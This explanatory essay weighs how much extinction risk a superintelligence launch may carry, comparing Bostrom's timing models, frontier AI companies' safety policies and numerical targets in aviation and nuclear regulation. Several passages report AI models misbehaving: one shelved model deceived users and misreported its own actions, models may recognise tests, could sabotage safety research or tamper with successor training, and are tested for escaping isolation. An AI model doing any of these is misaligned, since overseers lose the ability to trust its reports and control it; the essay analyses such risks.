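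Risk aversion makes the two deals unequal even if we ignore future generations. Bostrom's main formula applies risk aversion to the average amount of life, which is certain under the second deal. At γ = 0.26, the certain death of 20.6% of people is only about as bad as a 15.7% chance that everyone dies, so his risk-averse planner would prefer the second deal.

Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people by lottery differs from letting a technology go ahead. He also argued that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which matters to some egalitarians, whereas in the first deal everyone either lives or dies together.

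These replies explain why the second deal could be worse than we would think judging by its expected numbers alone. They weaken the commenter's argument, because some of what makes the second deal horrific is absent from the first. But the distinction between killing and allowing progress is less convincing for a developer than for a bystander, because a company that launches a system it believes has an 18.6% chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress.

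A different example separates the lack of consent from the horror of deliberate killing. Suppose a drug stops ageing but kills 18.6% of those who take it, and nobody can predict whom. A government that forced everyone to take it would commit an outrage, even though it would want nobody to die and would greatly raise average life expectancy. If the drug were voluntary, the risk to each person who took it would be the same, but many old people might reasonably take it, while young people could wait for a safer version.

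The objection to the compulsory drug therefore rests largely on the lack of consent, and it applies to a launch as well. A higher life expectancy for everyone isn't enough to justify either. But a launch can't be made voluntary, as the drug could, because nobody can opt out of the danger. A ban also lacks everyone's consent, and some old or sick people who would choose the gamble will die during the wait. However, waiting usually leaves the survivors free to launch later, whereas a catastrophe can't be reversed.

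### Why attempts to pause may backfire

Even if a later launch would be better, efforts to bring it about may fail or do harm. Bostrom discusses this as a problem of the "second best", because nobody can simply set the launch date. Apart from the dangers of pausing too early, creating an overhang or ending up with a permanent ban, his main concerns are these:

- Badly designed rules could add paperwork and slow useful applications without reducing the real danger.
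- Development could continue in secret, in less cooperative countries, or in military projects with an exemption from the pause.
- Countries could cheat on an agreement or accuse each other of cheating, and the campaign for a pause could itself intensify competition between them.
- Enforcement could require a powerful system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism.
- If people ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, they may trust later warnings less.
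- Campaigning could radicalise some supporters and provoke AI companies into sidelining safety researchers.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Several of the dangers, including military projects and conflict between countries, could also arise in an unrestricted race. He acknowledges that calls for a pause might help even if they fail, for example by attracting more money for safety work.

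He considers a pause less risky if the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says it is currently unclear who is ahead, and any lead amounts to a few months. If safety progress surges once a deployable system exists, as he assumes, a pause of less than four months could cut a 20% risk to 14%. With ordinary progress of 10% a year, the same pause would cut it only to 19.4%.

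A longer pause would require rivals to stop too. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both sides might temporarily suspend large training runs and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centres were idle. Such an agreement could avoid some of the dangers of a broader ban, but it would depend on each side being able to detect cheating.

### Who would have to agree

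Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and thinks the omission suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, but he would require at least the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

If people voted only in their own interest, the accepted risk could be considerably lower. The old and the sick raise the average death rate to about 0.8% a year, and a typical person's is much lower. Suppose the median person is about 30 and has a 0.2% chance of dying each year. With safety progress of 10% a year, no discounting and no improvement in the quality of life, that person would accept a risk of only 1.2% for an immediate launch, while a planner using the average death rate would accept about 6%. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the person would accept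 12% and the planner 16%, so impatience for a better life would bring the majority's accepted risk much closer to the planner's.

A majority vote wouldn't protect the minority who lost it, and a vote in one country wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. The result would affect a race only if it applied to every developer, as Gan's common rule does.

Häggström also argues that the launch models measure people's well-being and mostly ignore their actual preferences, such as his own concern for future generations. An advocate of an early launch could answer that people are confused about what they really want, but Häggström considers this unacceptable paternalism when everyone could die. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than name 20% or even 1%.

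That is a guess, and surveys of how likely people consider extinction can't confirm it. In one survey of American adults, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 26%, though the estimates were heavily skewed. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, which offered verbal categories instead of percentages, about 66% of Americans considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". Neither figure measures how much risk people would accept, since someone who expects a 26% chance of extinction may think that even 1% is intolerable.

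A survey of acceptable risk would also have to specify the alternative to launching now. If the only alternative were never launching, people's answers would be estimates of the break-even risk. If they could also wait for a safer system, they might give much lower answers, which would be the right ones to compare with the launch threshold.

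## What AI developers say about the risk they accept

AI developers already decide which systems are safe enough to release, and many publish policies on how they decide. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, lists twelve companies with such a policy and describes the aim as keeping risk at "an acceptable level". No leading developer appears to have published a number for that level.

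A target for residual risk would set how much danger may remain, after all safeguards, for a launch to go ahead. Only such a target is comparable with the risk at launch in the timing models, but readers can mistake developers' other statements about danger for one. A capability level describes what a system can do, and a system that reaches it needs extra safeguards. A risk rating, such as "low", is the developer's opinion of a particular system. An executive's forecast is a personal estimate of how AI will turn out for the world.

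Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". His forecast includes disasters short of extinction and depends on what every developer and government does. It doesn't mean that Anthropic would launch a system with a 25% chance of killing everyone. Amodei could believe that the danger would be as great or greater if Anthropic stopped.

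### Capability levels

The most precise figures in these policies concern what AI can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI makes two years' normal progress in one and automation is a plausible reason. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year to meet the second condition.

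In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. A day earlier, it had written in its safety report for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that the company based its decision that the threshold had been met on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones.

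Reaching a capability level doesn't show that the risk is high. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company announced that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. That finding didn't rule out a release, but it meant Astra needed stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model could pose severe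 risks.

### The standard for the remaining risk

Once a system reaches a capability level, the developer has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The table compares the standards the three companies set.

| Developer | Policy | Standard for the risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely or won't become significantly more likely, recommended for the whole industry |
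| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Plans to ensure that the company mitigates severe risks |

In an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised that if it couldn't put required safeguards in place immediately, it would reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. The "strong argument" standard is one of the industry recommendations, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following all of those alone.

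Its own commitments are mostly procedural. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. Outside reviewers must examine the report if it covers a model that has reached the automated-research level and the public version omits important information.

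The standard in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) depends on the meaning of "sufficiently". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the framework is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards mostly don't say how confident the company must be that the safeguards work. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

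OpenAI has since added more detailed procedures. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before employees can use it, and again before public release. It also describes safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it can't yet fully rely on the model's goals to prevent harm. It believes developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of isolation.

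Such tests could provide some of the evidence for a numerical target, for example by showing how often a model escapes. But a safety case doesn't need a number, since reviewers can judge that the evidence is strong enough without one.

Outsiders can do little to check such judgments. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest revision of the company's framework, describes the higher security standard as an improvement but finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited accountability to others.

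### What "low" could mean

Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low" in July 2026 and the risk from Opus 5.5 as "low" in September. The change suggests that the newer model was somewhat more dangerous, but the labels alone don't show how much more, or how close either model was to being too dangerous to release.

Other institutions attach different numbers to terms like "very unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for a probability of at most 10%, while American intelligence analysts use it for one between 5% and 20%. The analysts could therefore apply it to the 18.6% risk at launch in Bostrom's simplest timing model with 10% yearly progress.

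The uncertainty grows when a conclusion depends on several ratings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that the company has failed to notice. It adds that if a model did have this fault, other safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If those words mean 5% and 60%, the chance that such a fault exists and the safeguards would fail is 2%. If they mean 1% and 75%, it is 0.25%. Both readings are reasonable, and the first gives eight times the risk of the second.

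Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" rating with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the new models, and tests of their behaviour. It rates the fault as "unlikely" on two of these arguments and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. If "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, each starting from even odds, four independent arguments would together bring the probability down to about 2%. If they could all fail for the same reason, it might remain near 20%. Models that recognise tests could weaken more than one of the arguments, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment.

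### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its instructions and for telling users what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported its own actions.

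Jain's statement gave no figure for how often a model may overstep its instructions or mislead users. OpenAI may have used a numerical limit internally, but even a published limit would only have set a standard for how the model behaves in tests. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from it, OpenAI would also need to know how likely one such failure is to cause lasting harm.

Jain also described a trade-off. A model that stays strictly within its instructions may give up too easily at an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models. In the timing models, the planner gives up only time in exchange for safety. A real developer can also give up some of the product's usefulness, so it may be tempted to accept more risk even when it has plenty of time.

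About seven weeks after the announcement, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the next version. The delay shows that the company will sometimes wait for a safer system, as the planner does. But we can't tell from it how much risk OpenAI accepts, because a developer might wait seven weeks to cut a failure rate from 10% to 5%, or from 1% to 0.5%.

### Whether to set a number

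European rules require developers to set criteria for acceptable risk but largely let them choose those criteria. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its chapter on safety and security agree to define measurable tiers of risk and to explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must allow a margin for error and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must define the tiers by capabilities and may add estimates of risk, so they can comply without stating a probability of catastrophe.

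In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the code and California's law on advanced AI. The company says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Its answer to the legal requirement to justify its standard therefore still depends on the phrase "sufficiently minimize".

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss whether developers should state how much risk is too much. One of their examples is a limit on how much a system may increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They consider such thresholds more principled than capability levels, because the purpose of safety policy is to prevent harm. Good protections can make an otherwise dangerous capability almost harmless.

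Their main argument against relying on risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. Suppose researchers could run independent tests in which the system fails exactly as often as a real launch would end in catastrophe. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 18.6%, they would need 15 tests without a failure. For the 0.9% threshold that applies if only humanity's survival counts, they would need about 330. No real test comes close to this ideal, so any estimate depends heavily on expert judgment, and a developer eager to launch can choose the more convenient judgments.

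Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability levels, and base most decisions on the capability levels until risk estimates improve. For example, suppose a company sets a ceiling of 1% on the chance of a catastrophe, and believes that a system able to copy itself onto outside computers would have a 5% chance of causing one under present safeguards. The company would then treat that ability as a capability level that requires new safeguards, which would have to cut the risk by at least four fifths.

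Risk is hard to estimate, which is a good reason not to let a single number decide a launch but a weaker reason to keep the number secret. A developer that calls a risk acceptable has already made a rough estimate and compared it with some standard. Publishing the estimate and the standard would let outsiders challenge each separately. Koessler and colleagues say regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the thresholds, which matters more when most of the people at risk have no say in the launch.

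### Many releases instead of one launch

Even a published risk ceiling for today's systems would be hard to compare with the risk at launch. The timing models assume a single launch of a superintelligent system, whereas developers release many systems that fall short of superintelligence. Each release may carry only a small risk, but the risks add up. If a hundred releases split a total risk of 18.6% equally, each could carry only about 0.2%, and if the total were 0.9%, each could carry about 0.009%.

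Definitions of catastrophic harm also differ. California's law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A 1% risk of catastrophe under California's definition would be far less serious than a 1% risk of extinction.

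Anthropic is also concerned that current models could cause harm indirectly. A model that AI companies use widely in their own work might sabotage safety research or tamper with the training of its successors, which could make a later catastrophe more likely without doing visible damage at the time. In the timing models, such sabotage would be represented as slower safety progress or a higher risk at a later launch, rather than a failed launch today.

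Anthropic's test of whether benefits justify risks is also closer to the break-even risk than to the launch threshold, because an AI model could pass it even when waiting for more safety work would be better. To cover the same choice as the timing models, a Risk Report would have to compare releasing the AI model now with releasing it later.

### If others would launch anyway

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. It now argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

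The policy therefore allows Anthropic's decisions to take account of marginal risk, the danger one company adds to what the world already faces from others. If Anthropic uses this reasoning when the total danger from AI is high, it must describe its competitors' safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the reasoning plays a major part in a decision, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve it.

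How much a rival's launch reduces a company's marginal risk depends on how the two launches affect each other. Suppose the company's system has a 10% chance of killing everyone and the rival's has a 20% chance.

| Situation | Risk if the company holds back | Risk if it launches |
|---|---|---|
| The rival launches either way, and the dangers are independent | 20% | 28% |
| The rival launches either way, and any flaw in the company's system is also in the rival's | 20% | 20% |
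| The company's launch prevents the rival's | 20% | 10% |
| The company's launch prevents the rival's, which had only a 40% chance of happening | 8% | 10% |

In the first case, the rival's launch is almost no excuse, because the company still adds 8 percentage points of risk, nearly the 10 it would add alone. Current releases probably resemble this case most closely, since one company's new model rarely stops another from releasing its own.

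Launching may still be better if the company's continued presence makes the rival safer, for example because the rival adopts its safety research. To offset the added danger in the first case, this influence would have to cut the rival's risk from 20% to about 11%. A company that relies on this argument should therefore give evidence that its research affects others that much.

The third case is the strongest version of the argument, and it could apply to a superintelligence able to stop later, more dangerous launches. But the argument holds only if the company is right that its own system is safer and that the rival would launch. Two companies can each believe that their own system carries a 10% risk and the other's 20%, and both would then conclude that they should launch first, even though at least one of them is wrong about the risks.

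Companies that act on this argument can also make it true. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they may race only because each expects the other to. Each can then cite the other's launch as proof that waiting would have been useless. Anthropic defines marginal risk in terms of dangers that other systems "unavoidably" pose. If a rival would hold back when Anthropic did, the danger from the rival's system is avoidable, so the definition, applied strictly, excludes it.

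Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning one at the automated-research level, in two situations that depend on competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their own safety, it will delay until it matches their precautions.

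These promises don't cover the most likely situation, in which a rival is close behind and outsiders don't know how good its safeguards are. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to it. Both promises require strong or clear evidence about competitors, so the company can continue when that evidence is lacking.

OpenAI has a similar clause. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One careless developer could therefore give both companies a reason to relax their standards, although each would still have to justify doing so.

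Critics disagree about whether Anthropic should have made the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi accepts that Anthropic was right to admit in advance that it would not keep its earlier promises, but argues that breaking them will make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

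A limit on marginal risk also can't replace a limit on total risk. If five companies each launch a system with an independent 5% chance of killing everyone, each adds at most 5 percentage points and stays within a 5% limit, but the total risk is 23%. Only a rule that covers every developer could keep the total below a chosen level. Anthropic considers outside governance of all the leading developers the best way to carry out its recommendations.

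## Safety targets in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries

Some regulators have published numerical safety targets for decades. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators work to probabilities of one in a million or one in a billion, while the launch thresholds in the timing models are often above 10%. The gap is partly due to differences in units, because an industrial figure may apply to a single component or person over an hour or a year.

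### Aircraft

American regulations require any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". A catastrophic failure is one that would kill at least two people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, interprets "extremely improbable" as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The limit applies separately to each type of catastrophic failure, such as a loss of all hydraulic power.

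British officials derived the figure in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that failures in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. All such failures together should therefore cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one accident in a billion flight hours.

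If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, a fleet flying 10 million hours a year would average one such accident a year. The FAA says its numbers are not goals for the accident rate, and that the safety achieved in service has been acceptable.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so manufacturers show compliance by analysis. They work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, then combine the probabilities of those failures. The calculated probability can be far too low if the failures aren't independent, so manufacturers must also look for common causes such as fire, lightning or a design mistake. The FAA generally doesn't accept a calculation alone as proof. It also forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions such as failures that are physically implausible.

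For a superintelligence launch, aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe might be harder to meet than its numerical risk target. In the timing models, one undetected fault in the system's goals kills everyone. Regulators would normally refuse to certify an aircraft if the failure of one part could destroy it, however unlikely the manufacturer calculated that failure to be.

### Nuclear reactors

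In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two health objectives based on the risks people already face, according to the NRC's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other causes of cancer.

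The commission also uses rates that engineers can calculate more directly. Severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years. Core damage may not hurt anyone outside the plant if the containment building holds. If 100 reactors each ran for 40 years exactly at these limits, the chance of at least one core-damage accident would be 33%, and the chance of at least one large release would be 0.4%.

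The commission never defined "large release". Its staff gave up trying in 1993, after finding that the one-in-a-million limit was several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The commission's expert advisers considered two simpler targets adequate: core damage at most once in 10,000 reactor-years, and containment failure in at most a tenth of those accidents. Together these allow one serious release in 100,000 reactor-years.

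In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judged the risk calculations too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Operators instead follow detailed rules on design and operation, and the NRC uses its numerical goals to judge whether those rules are strict enough. Its 1983 policy left sabotage out of the goals because there was no basis for measuring the risk. A misaligned AI system that behaves well only during tests is more like a saboteur than an equipment failure, so a nuclear-style calculation might leave out the main danger.

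### Limits on the risk to one person

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates most workplaces. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks by how likely they are to kill any one person in a year.

| Yearly chance of death | How HSE regards the risk |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases |
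| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

These figures are guidelines, and most industries do much better than the upper limits require. Even in farming, forestry and related work, about 1 worker in 13,000 died in 1999–2000. Companies also use the document to set their own targets, but Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues find in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that companies apply it very unevenly. HSE (2025) is moving the framework to its website and does not intend to change the principles. It is also reviewing its guidance to inspectors on what is reasonably practicable.

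In the middle range, companies must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The launch threshold rests on similar reasoning, since the planner waits until the loss from another month's delay exceeds the value of the added safety. The main difference is that HSE deliberately gives extra weight to safety. The timing models also have no equivalent of HSE's upper limit on risk, so slow enough safety progress can justify launching at any risk below break-even.

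The public limit is ten times as strict as the workers' limit because members of the public have the risk imposed on them. This difference shows roughly how much weight a regulator gives to consent. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, with 10% yearly progress, the risk at launch is 18.6%. Dividing that by ten to account for the lack of consent would still leave nearly 2%.

### When many people could die at once

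Under a separate criterion for major industrial sites, HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to local people that remained after improvements to be just tolerable.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is stricter with nuclear sites. Its *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024) gives two targets for the frequency of accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually. New facilities should at least meet the basic level of 1 in 100,000 a year, and the objective, which reflects modern standards, is 1 in 10 million a year. For radiation doses to people outside the site, the target frequency falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in dose. None of these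 targets is a legal limit, and an operator may propose another method.

In 1980 the American commission's advisers suggested giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, with a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2. If the coefficient is an exponent on the number of deaths, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. Extinction, with 8 billion deaths at once, would count about 96 times as much as 8 billion separate deaths. The numerical objectives in the final policy don't include this weighting.

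Extending such criteria to extinction gives extreme results. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, HSE's limit for 50 deaths becomes 1 in 800 billion a year for 8 billion deaths. But HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam, so the criterion gives little support to a limit extrapolated to extinction. The public limit on individual risk, by contrast, is too lenient. It would permit a yearly chance of extinction as high as 1 in 10,000, because each person's own chance of dying is the same whether or not everyone else dies too. The two results differ by a factor of 80 million, and regulators designed neither limit for extinction.

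### The chance of igniting the atmosphere

One well-known limit concerns the risk of human extinction. In 1942, physicists working on the first atomic bombs feared that an explosion might start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the air or the sea. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, for *The American Weekly* in 1959. She reported that he would have stopped the work if the calculated chance of this had been above about three in a million, and that it was slightly lower.

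The evidence for this figure is weak. Buck was reporting a conversation about events 17 years earlier, and Compton's own memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), gives a different standard that doesn't include a number. According to the memoir, he and Robert Oppenheimer agreed that nobody should make the bombs without a firm conclusion that they couldn't ignite the air or the sea. The best-known technical study, which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote at Los Alamos in 1946, compares the energy such a reaction would release with the energy it would lose. It finds a margin of safety but doesn't estimate a probability. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical work, later denied there was ever a real chance of ignition.

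Justifying a probability of three in a million would also require extraordinary confidence in the physics. In 1954 scientists at the same laboratory misjudged how one form of lithium would behave, so the Castle Bravo test was about two and a half times as powerful as expected. If experts make even one serious mistake in a thousand such calculations, a calculated risk of three in a million is a poor guide to the true risk.

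In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark nevertheless called on AI companies to follow Compton's example. Before building a superintelligence, he said, they should calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of it. He told *The Guardian* that it wasn't enough for companies to feel good about the risk, and put his own estimate at about 90%. The newspaper gave Compton's figure as one in three million, a ninth of the figure Buck reported.

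Tegmark's estimate draws on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). He and three colleagues measured how often weaker AI models successfully oversaw stronger ones in games such as debates, then extrapolated to more capable systems. Applying these results to the control of a superintelligence is a matter of judgement. His proposal could still be useful if several companies had to publish their methods, because outsiders could then see where the estimates differ.

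Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested in interviews that the acceptable risk of extinction from AI should be around 1 in 100 million a year. He compares AI with nuclear power and argues for a stricter limit because extinction would be far worse than a reactor accident. His figure is a hundred times as strict as the American guideline for a large radioactive release from one reactor. It rests on a judgement about how much worse extinction would be, and a regulator could not enforce it until developers had some way to show compliance.

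### Putting the targets in the same units

A launch happens once, while most industrial limits apply every year. One way to compare them is to add up the yearly risk over 40 years, the average remaining lifespan in Bostrom's simplest model. For aircraft, the table instead uses 100,000 flight hours, roughly a long working life for one airliner.

| Target | What it covers | Published figure | Total risk |
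|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, catastrophic failure | One failure condition on one aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 0.01% |
| NRC, core damage | One reactor, possibly with no deaths | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.4% |
| NRC, large release | One reactor | 1 in a million a year | 0.004% |
| HSE, limit for the public | Death of one person | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.4% |
| HSE, 50 or more deaths | One industrial site | 1 in 5,000 a year | 0.8% |
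| ONR, 100 or more deaths, basic level | One nuclear site | 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.04% |
| Compton, as Buck reported | Everyone | 3 in a million, once | 0.0003% |
| Russell | Everyone | About 1 in 100 million a year | 0.00004% |

Converted in this way, HSE's limit for the public allows a total risk of 0.4%. The 18.6% in Bostrom's simplest model is about 47 times as high. With the same safety progress and a background extinction rate of 0.1% a year, the figure for a planner who cares only about humanity's survival is 0.9%, only about twice the converted limit. But the conversion makes launching look more acceptable, because it treats a risk of killing everyone at once as no worse than an equal risk to each person separately.

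The numbers also rest on different evidence. Engineers can measure how often valves and sensors fail, but they must calculate the probability of a rare accident from many such measurements. Estimates of AI catastrophe are not based on comparable measurements. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026, consultation draft) says inspectors may concentrate on the hazard itself if it is high or if knowledge of the risk is uncertain. For AI, that would mean asking first how much damage a system could do if its safeguards failed, as developers do when they set capability levels.

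### What the models need to produce a strict target

Turning the launch formula around shows how fast safety work would have to be for a planner to choose a given target. For people now alive, the required rate is

r = [(m0 + ρ) − (m1 + ρ) · q0/q1] / p* − (m0 + ρ)

With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the expression in square brackets is 0.0396. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 then requires r to be about 396 a year, so safety work must halve the risk every 15 hours.

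This is because each day of delay in this model loses about 1/9,000 of the value of a successful launch, through deaths and postponed benefits. A 1-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe lowers the expected value by slightly less, so the planner would not wait another day even to eliminate that risk entirely.

The next table gives the required halving time for three targets. The middle column uses the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year, with no discounting and no improvement in quality of life. The last column uses Binder's formula, in which only humanity's survival counts, with a background extinction rate of 0.1% a year.

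| Risk at launch | People now alive, 3% discount rate, life twice as good | People now alive, actual death rate, no discounting | Humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 26 days | 4.6 months | 2.8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15 hours | 3.5 days | 25 days |
| 3 in a million | 28 minutes | 2.5 hours | 18 hours |

The 0.4% target is less unrealistic than the others. It requires safety work to remove about 84% of the risk each year in the middle column and about 22% in the last column. Even the burst of progress that Bostrom assumes removes only 70% a year.

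A planner who cares only about humanity's survival would also wait until the launch risk fell to 1 in 10,000, even with ordinary safety progress, if the other dangers to humanity were small enough. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the background extinction rate must be about 1 in 100,000 a year. The rate from natural disasters alone is lower than this threshold, but adding the other dangers in Ord's estimates raises it to about 85 times the threshold. Whether this planner agrees with industrial regulators therefore depends mostly on how dangerous the world would be without superintelligence.

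Growiec and Prettner's growth model gives limits from 0.28% (misprinted as 0.0028%) down to about 0.001% without any fast safety work, but these are break-even risks, not launch thresholds.

Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers in his paper. But the halving times are so short that moderate changes to the inputs wouldn't make a 1-in-10,000 target optimal for people now alive. Justifying that target would require giving much more weight to later generations or to humanity's survival.

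Imposing that target anyway would greatly shorten their expected remaining lives if safety progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 81 years to launch. In the simplest model, their expected remaining life would be about 220 years, compared with 910 at the best launch date. If safety work halved the risk every year, the wait would be 12 years and the expected remaining life 1,040 years, only about 16% below the best result.

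### A double standard or a higher cost of delay

One explanation for the gap is that the standard used in the models is laxer for AI than the standards for other dangerous technologies. Another is that industrial targets suit cases where delay does little harm and safety measures are inexpensive. An airline can keep flying its older aircraft while engineers improve a new one, and a country can generate electricity in other ways while it waits for a safer reactor. One of the NRC's goals is that nuclear power should be no riskier than competing ways to generate electricity.

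Industrial regulators also limit how much they will spend on safety. The American advisers' 1980 proposal suggested spending up to $5 million to prevent one early death from a reactor accident, after adjusting for accidents with many deaths. Regulators with strict targets still consider costs, and they might choose looser targets if each year of extra safety work led to millions of deaths.

Medicine is a useful comparison because delaying treatment is often dangerous. If an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling in the body's main artery, bursts, the patient will almost certainly die without an operation. Surgeons and patients therefore accept an operation with a high risk of death. In the IMPROVE trial (2014), more than a third of patients with a suspected rupture died within 30 days, whichever of two kinds of repair their surgeons planned.

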